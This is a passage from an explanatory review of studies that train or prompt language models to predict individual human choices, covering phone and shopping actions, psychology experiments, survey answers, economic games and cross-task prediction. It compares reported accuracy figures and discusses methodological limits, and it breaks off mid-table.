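Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, predicted what people did next on their phones. They used 28 days of screenshots from 20 adults who used their phones for at least an hour every day. The 1.9 million screenshots cover 1,837 hours of use, and a model that processes images turned them into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The task is to predict a person's next eight actions from the latest 16. An action lasts about 15 seconds, so eight actions cover roughly two minutes of phone use.

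Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then scored the similarity between predicted and actual actions from 0 to 1. A prediction with the right activity but some wrong details might score 0.6, and predicting music videos for someone who is debugging a program would score 0.

The researchers' own system, LongNAP, uses the record in four steps:

1. It writes a brief guess about what the person is doing.
2. It uses the guess as a search query to find notes it made about similar moments earlier in the person's record.
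3. It revises the guess in light of those notes and predicts the next eight actions.
4. During training it makes several predictions for each moment. Those that best match what the person did become more likely in future, and the reasoning behind the best one goes into its notes.

Each person had their own LongNAP, trained on their first two weeks and tested on their fourth week. The table gives the average similarity over the 20 people. Qwen is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small model LongNAP is built on.

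| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted with the latest actions | 0.18 |
| Qwen, prompted with similar earlier moments as well | 0.20 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on the person's actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini, prompted with the latest actions | 0.26 |
| Gemini, prompted with similar earlier moments as well | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

Adding the older record to the prompt barely helped either model, and ordinary fine-tuning on the person's own actions helped little more. The record became useful only when the model was trained to search it and reason about the results. In a test on five people, LongNAP's score fell from 0.38 to 0.32 without the search and to 0.30 without the written reasoning.

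Training on the person being simulated also seems to matter. Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others. It scored about 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Gemini with earlier moments in its prompt. Models trained on the five people's own records averaged 0.38. The two results did not use identical test data, but the gap between 0.26 and 0.38 is large.

Even so, only 17% of LongNAP's predictions reached a similarity of 0.5, the researchers' threshold for a mostly correct prediction. Among the tenth of predictions with the highest confidence, 26% did. The researchers measured confidence by how closely 20 predictions for the same moment agreed. Because this measure isn't a stated probability, the result shows that confidence rises with accuracy but not that it is calibrated.

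Some of the accuracy reflects routine. One participant used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, and even ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.40 for them. The study has no baseline that repeats the last eight actions, which would have shown how much routine explains. Gemini scored the predictions in both training and testing, so LongNAP may partly have learned to make predictions that Gemini scores highly. Two of the researchers compared pairs of predictions by hand and preferred LongNAP's 79% of the time. The descriptions of what people did are also imperfect. In a trial on one researcher's computer, descriptions made from screenshots alone scored only 0.60 against ones written by people.

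A much simpler program can predict a person's computer habits. Matti, Dillenbourg and Novelli (2023), in *A Click Ahead*, trained a small neural network on about a week of one person's computer use. From almost 500 possible next actions, the network chose the right one 35% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with LongNAP's 17%, because LongNAP has to write descriptions of eight actions instead of choosing one from a list.

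The phone study has no comparison with demographics, surveys or interviews, and no games or lotteries.

### The next click in an online shop

Shopping records are closer to economic choices because some of the clicks are purchases. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used about 231,000 actions by 3,526 shoppers in 31,865 Amazon sessions. To predict each action after the first, a model received the text of the current page and everything the shopper had seen and done earlier in the session. The prediction had to match the action exactly, including the words of a search or the product clicked.

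They also tested the models on OPeRA (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller data set of 692 Amazon sessions from 51 people, recorded by a browser extension over four weeks. The purchase columns in the table give F1 scores for predicting whether the shopper ends the session by buying or leaving.

| Method | Amazon: next action | Amazon: purchase | OPeRA: next action | OPeRA: purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
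| Best prompted model | 11.9% | 0.20 | 21.3% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.3% | 0.12 | 4.1% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16.7% | 0.27 | 32.0% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with reasons | 17.3% | 0.34 | 35.1% | 0.76 |

The best prompted model was DeepSeek-R1 on the Amazon data and GPT-4.1 on OPeRA. In the last row, the training data also included a reason for each action, made up by another language model. Fine-tuning made the small Qwen model better than far larger prompted models. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones might narrow the gap.

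Some of the purchase scores are unimpressive, because a model could probably match them by predicting a purchase every time. About 14% of the Amazon sessions ended in a purchase. If the share was the same in the test, this strategy would have an F1 of 0.24, higher than any prompted model's. In the cleaned version of OPeRA, 208 of 527 sessions end with the shopper leaving without buying. If Lu and colleagues tested on similar sessions, the same strategy would score about 0.75, about the same as the best fine-tuned model.

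Prompted models bought too often and rarely changed a search. Real shoppers searched 2.8 times per session on average, often to correct or narrow their first attempt. One person searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the second search, while Claude clicked on a product from the first. Lu and colleagues suspect that prompted models buy too often because developers train them to complete tasks, which in a shop means buying something. Including a record of the person's own clicks in the prompt was not enough to overcome this tendency.

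Fine-tuning on these sessions mainly corrects how the model simulates shoppers in general, since its prompt included neither a description of the person nor any of their earlier sessions. Lu and colleagues also tested the model on held-out sessions rather than held-out people, so the training data may have included other sessions by the same shoppers. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) describes a later system, Customer-R1, that is personalised to each shopper.

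OPeRA contains the data needed to compare records of behaviour with self-reports. Its participants answered a survey about their demographics, shopping habits and personality, and could also give a 20-minute interview. Pop-ups occasionally asked them why they had just done something. But in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, models receive both the description of the person and the person's earlier actions, so the scores don't show which one helped. To separate their effects, the same model would have to predict the same clicks from the description alone, from the actions alone and from both. Lu and colleagues' tests only compare prompting with fine-tuning.

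Purchases in both data sets are choices about the shopper's own money, but neither data set includes an economic game or a lottery. The OPeRA researchers did not record the checkout page, so they counted a click on a button such as "buy now" as a purchase.

### From the next click to an unfamiliar choice

None of these researchers had people play games or choose between lotteries for money, so the remedy that Park and colleagues propose is untested on games. Success at predicting clicks would be weak evidence that the remedy works, because a model can predict the next click without learning much about the person.

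One reason is that the current situation already narrows what a person is likely to do next. A shopper who has just mistyped a search will probably correct it, whoever they are, and the page on the screen limits what anyone can click. In a one-shot dictator game, though, there is no previous move to continue, and every player faces the same options. The model has to predict how this person will differ from other players, and it can only do that with information about the person.

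A record of similar actions also lets the model predict from frequency. If someone has opened their email after seven of their last ten alarms, a model can predict that they will do it again without inferring why. The same record contains no dictator games, in which a person decides how much money to give a stranger. To predict that choice, the model would first have to infer something like generosity from messages and purchases, then work out how much a person that generous would give.

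Each of those steps loses information. Suppose a model's estimate of generosity correlates with people's real generosity at 0.3, and real generosity correlates with giving in the game at 0.5. If the record is related to giving only through generosity, the estimate would correlate with giving at 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The estimate would then account for about 2% of the variation in giving between people, even though neither step is unusually weak.

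Training is also harder. LongNAP could learn from its mistakes because the person's next actions soon showed whether a prediction was right. A model predicting someone's first public goods game gets no such feedback from that person. It would have to learn from other people's games, together with records of those people's everyday behaviour.

"Easier" here means that the record contains more information about the outcome, not that a higher percentage of predictions are correct. Random guessing in a prisoner's dilemma is right half the time, while 17% is a respectable score for predicting the exact next click on a page full of links.

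There is already some reason to doubt the remedy for risky choices, because the risky activities that Frey and colleagues' participants reported were almost unrelated to their behaviour in risk tasks. A phone might record some of these activities more accurately than people report them, but that won't help much if the activities have little to do with the tasks. The remedy is more promising for generosity, because people who are generous in one game tend to be generous in others. A phone or email record could include donations, loans to friends and shared bills, which resemble a dictator game far more than most clicks do. But such events are rare, and a model would have to find them among hundreds of thousands of other actions.

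## Fine-tuning on the choices of many people

A model that has to predict someone's first move in an unfamiliar game can at least learn how other people play such games. Several research groups have fine-tuned language models on hundreds of thousands or millions of human choices and answers. Most of these models reproduce group behaviour much better than before, but their gains in predicting individuals are small, and some predict individuals worse.

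### How an experiment becomes training text

The best-known of these models is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained it on data from 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They rewrote every experiment as plain text so that one model could process gambles, memory tests and learning tasks. The resulting data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants.

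In an invented example, a transcript begins with the rules of a game with two slot machines. It then records that the participant chose machine B and won 54 points, chose B again and won 12, and switched to A. At each choice, the model assigns a probability to each machine based on all the preceding text. Training lowers the average negative log likelihood of the participants' choices. The model uses the rules and winnings to predict these choices, but the training loss doesn't include its predictions of the rules and winnings themselves.

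Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with public weights. They left its 70 billion weights unchanged and trained about 100 million additional ones, or 0.15% of the original number. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

### New people and new tasks

For each experiment, the researchers trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised cognitive models, which psychologists write for one kind of task. They then tested on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the negative log likelihood, so lower is better.

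| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave every actual choice a probability of 0.64, and 0.58 if it gave each a probability of 0.56. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

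The new tasks differ from those in Psych-101 to varying degrees. The planning task kept the structure of the Psych-101 version but replaced its spaceships with magic carpets. The slot-machine game had three machines, while Psych-101 has games with two and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Logical reasoning was a new domain, and Centaur's absolute score there is poor. The items were based on the American law school admission test, whose questions have five options. If every response was a choice among five, giving each option equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

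Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six other kinds of experiment, including economic games and moral decisions. Centaur predicted behaviour well in all of them, while smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did so less consistently.

In the main tests, Centaur's prompt includes the held-out person's own earlier choices in the same experiment. If the person has kept trying the less familiar machine, for example, Centaur can predict that they will continue. This is much easier than predicting their first choice in a different game.

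The researchers also had Centaur play using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one slot-machine task, it scored 54.1 on average, and people scored 52.8. In the planning task, Centaur learned only from past rewards in some runs, planned ahead in others and mixed the two in others, and people vary in the same way. Centaur therefore reproduces some of the variety in a population, but these runs do not correspond to particular people.

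### Instructions and shortcuts

A model can often predict the next choice in a repeated task from earlier choices and rewards, without using the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that Centaur does this. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, they manipulated its input to test whether its accuracy comes from understanding the tasks or from superficial statistical cues. They describe its understanding of instructions as a fundamental limitation.

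This matters for simulating individuals because a new game may differ from a familiar one only in its rules. If one version of a public goods game doubles the common pot and another quadruples it, a model that mostly continues familiar patterns won't adjust its predictions to the change.

Huang and colleagues used their benchmark, BehaviorBench, to test how well 17 models could predict the distribution of a population's answers, instead of answering as one person after another. Centaur had the worst average rank on this task, but it was among the best at answering as individuals, the only one of the two tasks it had been trained on.

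Other critics question the claim that Centaur simulates human thinking. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls for careful examination of the training data before interpreting such a model's performance. A model that works differently from a mind can still be useful for prediction, so these objections matter less here than the one about instructions.

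Peng and colleagues at Columbia tried Centaur as the base for their digital twins, with unsatisfactory results. One reason may be that the twins' prompts differ from Centaur's training data. That data, Psych-101, has about 4,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per participant, mostly a single experiment preceded by its instructions. A Columbia survey history has roughly 30,000 tokens and covers hundreds of unrelated questions. Centaur was not trained to connect such a history to a new decision.

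### Why separate experiments teach group patterns

Each Psych-101 transcript follows one participant through one experiment. A model can learn from many such transcripts how people generally behave in a task and how a person's early choices in it predict their later ones. But it cannot learn from them how a person's choices in one experiment relate to their choices in another.

Suppose half of all people share their money in a dictator game and half cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The same people might do both, so that knowing one choice reveals the other. The two choices might also be unrelated, or the people who share might be exactly those who defect. If each participant plays only one of the games, the data will show the same even split in all three cases.

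A model trained on these data does best by giving cooperation a probability of 0.5 for everybody, which scores 0.69. If the same people do both, training on players of both games could bring the score close to zero. Adding more single-game players would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise, but the model still couldn't learn the connection from them.

The original language model may already have learned something about the connection from its general training, which included a lot of text about generous and selfish people. Fine-tuning on separate experiments gives no feedback on whether what it learned is right. Asano and colleagues instead trained Cross-Centaur on pairs of tasks done by the same person.

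### Socrates: closer to the group, further from the person

A large set of survey experiments shows that group and individual accuracy can move in opposite directions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025). They call the data set SocSci210 and the models they trained on it Socrates. Two of the four researchers, Joon Sung Park and Michael Bernstein, also worked on the Stanford study.

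Each training example consists of a demographic profile, the text the participant read, a question and the answer. Participants gave about seven answers each on average, but each example includes only one, so the only information about the individual is demographic. Participants answered yes or no or chose a point on a scale, for example to rate how worried they were about the economy, so few of the questions resemble a paid choice.

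The researchers trained on 170 studies and tested on the other 40. They calculated individual accuracy from the average error, as in the Columbia study. For groups, they used the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers, where lower is better. Qwen in the table is Qwen2.5-14B.

| Method | Individual accuracy | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.9% | 0.174 |
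| Qwen, prompted | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on the answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen, trained on contrasting pairs | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Random resample of the real answers | – | 0.125 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the match with the distribution of people's answers by 26% but lowered individual accuracy by 3.4 points. The 26% is measured from a weak baseline, because before training Qwen's distributions were no closer to people's than uniform guessing. Still, the distance after training was 0.151, not far from the 0.125 between the real answers and a random resample of them.

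Kolluri and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy using an example of ten men aged 42 who answer the same question. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model given only their age and sex cannot tell them apart, so the most faithful simulation answers 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. Its answers are off by 0.92 points on average. A model that always answers 1 is off by only 0.80 on average, although its distribution of answers is very different from the men's. On a scale with a range of 2, the faithful simulation therefore has an accuracy of 54%, compared with 60% for the constant answer.

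The spread of the predictions supports this explanation. With all scales converted to run from 0 to 1, people's answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.192, compared with 0.154 for GPT-4o's answers and 0.195 for those of the fine-tuned Llama version of Socrates. Because the fine-tuned model is poor at predicting which people will answer high and which low, its extra variety mostly adds error.

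In training on contrasting pairs, the model instead receives one person's profile with that person's answer and a different answer that someone else gave to the same question, and it learns to prefer that person's own answer. This rewards the model for telling people apart, and it gave the best individual accuracy in the table. But the gain over the prompted model was only 1.1 points, about what one would expect if demographics contain little information about the answers.

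Fine-tuning helped more when the test resembled the training data. Kolluri and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama3-8B, on three quarters of the conditions in a set of studies, such as different versions of a news story, and tested it on the remaining conditions from the same studies. Its accuracy in predicting individual responses rose from 71.0% to 74.2%. With written reasons added to the training data, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of responses fell by 71%.

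In another test, training on contrasting pairs from a tenth of the participants raised accuracy on other participants in the same studies from 71% to 75%, and adding more participants improved it little further. The researchers suspect that their models are too small to benefit from more data. The demographic facts may also contain too little information to predict answers more accurately, as seemed to be the case for attitudes in the Stanford study.

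### BehaviorBench: two targets with different limits

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap with broader training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B on 649,394 examples from economic games, a personality questionnaire and research papers, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. Fine-tuning improved the match with human distributions by 46% to 63%, but improved individual predictions by only 4.0% to 12.3%.

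The researchers attribute this to the difference between predicting a distribution of choices and predicting an individual's choice. The distribution is p(y | c), the probability of each choice y in a situation c. An individual prediction needs p(y | x, c), which also depends on the person's characteristics x. A model can match the distribution exactly by learning how often people make each choice, but to predict individual choices it also has to learn which people make which choice.

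The two percentages also have different limits. The distance between distributions can fall almost to zero, while individual error cannot, because people are inconsistent and the data describe them incompletely. If choices follow a bell curve and a model's information about each person correlates with their choices at r, the best predictions reduce the error from predicting the average for everyone by

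1 − √(1 − r²).

At r = 0.2 the reduction is 2%, and at 0.4 it is 8%. A perfect predictor of people's average choices in the Stanford games would give a reduction of 25%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. An individual gain of 12% could therefore be substantial if it came from telling people apart. But some of it may come from correcting the model's average prediction, which needs no information about the individual.

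The two scores conflict clearly in the bomb game, in which players decide how many of 100 boxes to open. The models had to predict each person's number from that person's moves in other games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the small Qwen3-4B scored 0.177 on both individual error and distance between distributions. The two scores are equal when a model gives everyone the same answer, so Qwen probably gave nearly everyone the same answer. Centaur had the best distribution of all 20 models, with a distance of 0.053, but its individual error was 0.295. That is worse than the error of about 0.25 that would come from copying a randomly chosen player, if choices follow a bell curve. Centaur's predictions were realistic as a group, but it seems to have assigned them to the wrong people.

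Across the whole benchmark, Centaur ranked second on distributions and 18th on individuals, while Claude Opus 5 ranked third on distributions and first on individuals. Centaur's answers had 93% of the human spread, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 5.

The two versions of Socrates based on Qwen show the effect of the training method in the same test. The ordinary fine-tuned version gave no usable answers in the prisoner's dilemma. Over the other eight game roles, its average error was 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the version trained on contrasting pairs. But the latter's two scores in the bomb game were also both 0.177, so part of its advantage comes from safe, nearly constant answers, like those of one of the Stanford fine-tuned models.

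The prisoner's dilemma leaves less room for this kind of caution, and no model did well. When the prompt included the person's moves in other games, the best of the 20 models was wrong 44% of the time. The distribution scores imply that at least 54% of players made the same choice. Predicting that choice for everyone would have been wrong at most 46% of the time, so the best model gained very little, if anything, from the other games.

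About 44,000 of Huang and colleagues' training examples, or 7%, linked a person's moves in several games to their move in another. The overall gain of 4.0% to 12.3% also covers personality questions, repeated rounds of one game and other tasks, so it doesn't show how much those examples helped.

### The Large Behavioral Model: traits and reported decisions

A model can also learn from fewer people with more detailed profiles. In *Decoding the Human Factor*, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) at OMGene AI Lab took this approach, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to create their Large Behavioral Model. The study was designed for 2,500 volunteers, mostly in the United States and some in Israel, who completed about 20 questionnaires. From these, the researchers calculated 74 trait scores, including measures of personality, impulsivity, optimism and loneliness.

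The volunteers also answered multiple-choice questions about 55 scenarios involving trust, conflict, risk or rules. Some scenarios concerned major life events, some concerned events of the past year, and some were hypothetical. For instance, volunteers recalled being pressured to take a shortcut at work and reported whether they refused, compromised or complied. None of the outcomes is an observed choice with money at stake, and the researchers acknowledge that reported decisions may differ from real ones.

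They trained on three quarters of the scenarios and tested on the rest. The table gives the share of correct answers by the number of traits in the prompt. Most questions had five options.

| Number of traits | Large Behavioral Model | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Grok 4 | Llama before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.0% | 46.4% | 37.0% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 46.8% | 38.4% | 42.4% |
| 20 | 62.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% | 42.7% |
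| 40 | 61.5% | 47.2% | 39.9% | 42.8% |
| 74 | 62.8% | 46.8% | 37.9% | 42.7% |

With only the Big Five scores, the fine-tuned model and Claude did not differ significantly. With scores on 20 traits, the fine-tuned model was 16 points ahead, and the additional scores had not improved Claude's results. Yellin and colleagues conclude that prompting reaches a "complexity ceiling" and that a model needs fine-tuning to use a detailed profile.

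The comparison suggests that training can teach a model what a long list of trait scores implies. But the fine-tuned model had learned from many examples of how these traits relate to these kinds of decision, while Claude had seen none. A comparison with a standard statistical method trained on the same traits and answers could have shown whether a language model is needed at all. Grok's reported accuracy is also puzzling, because it is 45.4% instead of 37.0% in a separate comparison with the Big Five.

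The test holds out scenarios rather than people, so the same volunteers can appear in both training and test. The prompts give age, sex and trait scores to two decimal places, which would often identify a person. The model could therefore learn that a particular profile belongs to someone who usually compromises. This may not explain the whole improvement from five to 20 traits, because five exact scores would often be enough to identify someone. A test on held-out people is still needed to rule out this explanation.

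The prompts can also contain hints about the answer. In one example, the model has to predict a participant's action after receiving their own account of the event and their statement that the action had little downside for the relationship. All the models in the comparison received such context, so this doesn't favour the fine-tuned one, but it makes the task different from predicting a future choice. The data belong to OMGene, so outsiders cannot easily check any of these possibilities.

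### Models trained to be helpful

A developer first trains a base model to continue text, then usually trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that human evaluators approve of. Nearly every model in these comparisons has been through this second stage, called post-training or alignment. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) asked whether alignment makes models worse at predicting people.

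The researchers compared 120 base models with the post-trained versions from the same developers. For each decision, they took the probabilities each model gave the possible choices and correlated them with what people did. The table shows the number of pairs in which each version had the higher correlation, after they removed pairs with unreliable or very weak predictions.

| Task | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
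|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding over 20 rounds whether to believe a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with two options per player | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds. They still won about five to one when both versions received identical prompts, so prompt format does not explain the result.

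The number of earlier rounds seems to matter more than the type of game. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model was better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model was better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4. The same reversal occurred in negotiation and persuasion, though the post-trained models' lead in the first round was small.

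Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training shifts a model from what people do towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. They describe its effect with the formula

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where the reward measures how much evaluators approve of an answer, and a smaller β allows training to change the model more. Suppose a base model expects 60% of people to accept a low offer and 40% to refuse out of anger. If accepting earns one more point of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4. The model now expects 92% to accept, and most of the angry refusals have disappeared from its predictions.

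In the one-shot games, theory predicted people's choices fairly well. Their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 and base models' at 0.28. This supports the part of the explanation that concerns theory, but approval and theory do not always favour the same choice. The equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect, which evaluators might like less than cooperation. It is therefore unclear whether approval moves the models towards the equilibrium.

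These results concern people in general. The prompts contained no information about the person from outside the current game, and for lotteries and one-shot games the researchers compared predictions with the share of participants who chose each option. The post-trained models' advantage on lotteries was therefore in predicting which gambles are popular, not which person would take them.

A base model is therefore worth trying when the simulation has a log of earlier rounds in the same game. The post-trained version is the better starting point for a single choice between lotteries or a first move. Kolluri and colleagues and Yellin and colleagues both started from post-trained models. Some of Socrates' improvement on distributions may come from restoring variety that post-training had removed, which a model can do without learning how particular people differ from one another.

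## Training a model to carry one person's choices from task to task

Centaur was trained on separate experiments, whereas Asano and colleagues gave the same 601 people six tasks each. They trained a model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. They also tested the model with a different person's choices, which helps separate what it learned about individuals from what it learned about the tasks.

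### Twelve tasks, six per person

The data set, Cross-Psych-101, has four groups of three tasks. A "bandit" is a game modelled on slot machines.

| Group | Task | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Two-armed bandit | Chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one that can win or lose points |
| Bandit | Restless bandit | Chooses among four options whose rewards drift over time |
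| Bandit | Correlated bandit | Chooses among 30 options in a row, where neighbours pay similar amounts |
| Tradeoff | One-shot gamble | Chooses between two lotteries with stated odds, 20 times |
| Tradeoff | Temporal discounting (unpaid) | Chooses between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later |
| Tradeoff | Shuffled cards | Turns over cards for small gains until they stop or hit a card that costs them points and ends the round |
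| Structure | Classification | Sorts figures into two classes by a hidden rule |
| Structure | Estimation | Estimates one medical test result from two others |
| Structure | Odd one out (unpaid) | Picks the picture that differs from the other two |
| Social | Public goods game | Contributes up to 20 tokens, first without knowing what others give, then for each of 21 possible averages |
| Social | Social value orientation (unpaid) | Picks one of nine ways to divide money with a stranger, 15 times |
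| Social | Ultimatum game | Offers part of 100 points and states the lowest offer they would accept |

Each participant did two randomly chosen groups of tasks, so about 300 people did each group and 93 to 105 did each pair. All were US residents who said they were fluent in English. They typically finished in 36 minutes and received £5, and they could earn a bonus from one of the nine paid tasks.

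Asano and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. They fine-tuned it on Psych-101 to make their own, much smaller version of Centaur, and then on the new data to make Cross-Centaur. In one training example, the model might receive a participant's record from the restless bandit and predict which cards they turned over in the card task.

The two tasks in an example can also be the same. The record then seems to come from a different part of the task, since participants chose between lotteries 20 times but the prompt describes a task with ten choices.

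### The person's own record, a stranger's or none

Asano and colleagues tested Cross-Centaur on held-out people with three versions of the prompt. One contained the person's own record from the first task, another a different participant's record from it, and the last only the rules of the task to be predicted. The table gives the negative log likelihood, so lower is better.

| Task to predict | Own record | Another person's record | No record |
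|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Tradeoff | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Social | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

On tradeoff tasks, the model scores 0.068 better with the person's own record than with a stranger's. Because the score is a logarithm, this means the model typically gives the person's actual choice about 7% more probability (e^0.068 ≈ 1.07), for instance 45% instead of 42%. That is a small gain for one choice, but over ten choices it makes the whole sequence almost twice as probable.

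The gain is 5% to 6% on social tasks, about 2% on bandit tasks and less than 1% on structure tasks. Bandit choices may benefit less because they depend heavily on the rewards a person has just received, which every version of the prompt includes. Someone choosing between two lotteries or two ways of dividing money gets no such feedback, so their preferences probably matter more.

In all three versions, the model also has the person's earlier choices in the second task, so these figures measure what a record adds to those choices. A record might add more when the model predicts a first move, since there are no earlier choices, but Asano and colleagues don't report first moves separately. First moves are hard to predict. In Huang and colleagues' test across games, even the best of the 20 models was off by an average of 24.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

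The comparison may also overstate how much the person's own record helps. Cross-Centaur has learned to rely on the record, so a stranger's record will sometimes lead it to predict wrongly, and it was never trained on prompts without a record. A model trained only to predict the second task might do better than Cross-Centaur does with a stranger's record or with none, which would make the advantage of the person's own record smaller.

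### Within a group and between groups

Each score above is an average over records from the same task, from another task in the same group and from a task in a different group. Asano and colleagues also report the three cases separately, and the next table shows how much better the scores are in each case with the person's own record than with a stranger's.

| Task to predict | Record from the same task | From another task in the group | From a different group |
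|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Tradeoff | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

Between groups of tasks, the advantage almost disappears. For example, knowing how someone plays slot machines (bandit tasks) or divides money hardly helps the model predict which lotteries they will choose. On bandit tasks, Cross-Centaur did slightly better with no record (0.745, where lower is better) than with the person's own record from a different group (0.754). This agrees with Chapman and colleagues' finding that people's choices about risk are mostly unrelated to their social choices.

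Within the tradeoff group, a record from another task raises the probability the model assigns to the person's actual choice by about 8%. That is more than one might expect from the weak correlations between risk tasks in Frey and colleagues' data. A preference that affects several tradeoff tasks is a more likely explanation than carelessness. If some participants answered carelessly throughout, the model could have improved by learning to make less confident predictions for them. But those participants would probably have been careless in both of their groups, and a record from one group barely improves predictions in the other.

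The gain from a record of the same task is harder to interpret. In the card task, the model predicts the number of the card the participant turned over. The cards are face down, so the number has nothing to do with the person's willingness to take risks. But if someone always turns cards from left to right, their record makes their next card much easier to predict. Some of the 0.130 gain could come from habits like this.

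Records of the same task also account for much of the average gain on social tasks. With a record from another social task, the gain is only 0.036, or about 4% more probability, which is close to the gain on bandit tasks. Generosity or fairness seems to carry over between games, but it helps the model much less than earlier choices in the same game do. The results don't show which of the three social tasks predict one another best.

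### Better predictions without knowing the person

In their main comparison, Asano and colleagues tested Cross-Centaur against Centaur and the original Qwen3-8B, each with the person's own record in its prompt. The scores come from separate runs, so they differ somewhat from those above.

| Task to predict, and source of the record | Qwen3-8B, untuned | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
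| Tradeoff, same task | 1.031 | 1.069 | 0.987 |
| Tradeoff, same group | 0.913 | 0.950 | 0.872 |
| Tradeoff, different group | 0.754 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Social, same task | 1.053 | 1.043 | 1.009 |
| Social, same group | 1.160 | 1.171 | 1.127 |
| Social, different group | 1.208 | 1.204 | 1.160 |

Cross-Centaur has the best score in every row. On tradeoff tasks, though, nearly all of its improvement over Centaur with a record from a different task group must come from learning how people in general behave in these tasks. The improvement is 0.082, and in the paper's own control, replacing the person's record with a stranger's worsens the score by only 0.002. Asano and colleagues nevertheless take Cross-Centaur's improvement with records from other task groups as support for individual "behavioral signatures" that carry over between tasks.

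The untuned model did better than Centaur in seven of the 12 comparisons, including all three on tradeoff tasks, so training on millions of choices from separate experiments didn't reliably help with these new ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports similarly mixed results on experiments its models hadn't trained on. In a loss-aversion task, the untuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.53 (lower is better) and its fine-tuned version 0.54, while the original, much larger Centaur scored 0.51. But in a task comparing choices from description with choices from experience, fine-tuning improved Qwen's score from 0.46 to 0.38.

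Asano and colleagues also tried asking the untuned model to reason before predicting, or giving it a numerical summary of the person's earlier behaviour. Both made its predictions much worse. With a record from the same tradeoff group, its score (lower is better) rose from 0.913 to 1.267 with reasoning and to 1.254 with the summary. A short profile of past play, like the type vectors discussed earlier, is therefore not automatically easier for a model to use than the record itself.

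It is uncertain how much Cross-Centaur improves on the untuned model, Qwen3-8B. When predicting bandit choices from a record of the same task, Qwen3-8B scored 0.928 in the main comparison but 2.007 in the test with swapped records, a difference Asano and colleagues don't explain. Cross-Centaur's scores were much more consistent, at 0.812 and 0.792, so the comparison between its three kinds of prompt is more trustworthy than the comparison between models.

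### Tasks left out of the training

To test the model on unfamiliar tasks, Asano and colleagues removed some tasks from the training data, both as records and as tasks to predict. The table gives the results for the tradeoff and social groups.

| Task left out | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
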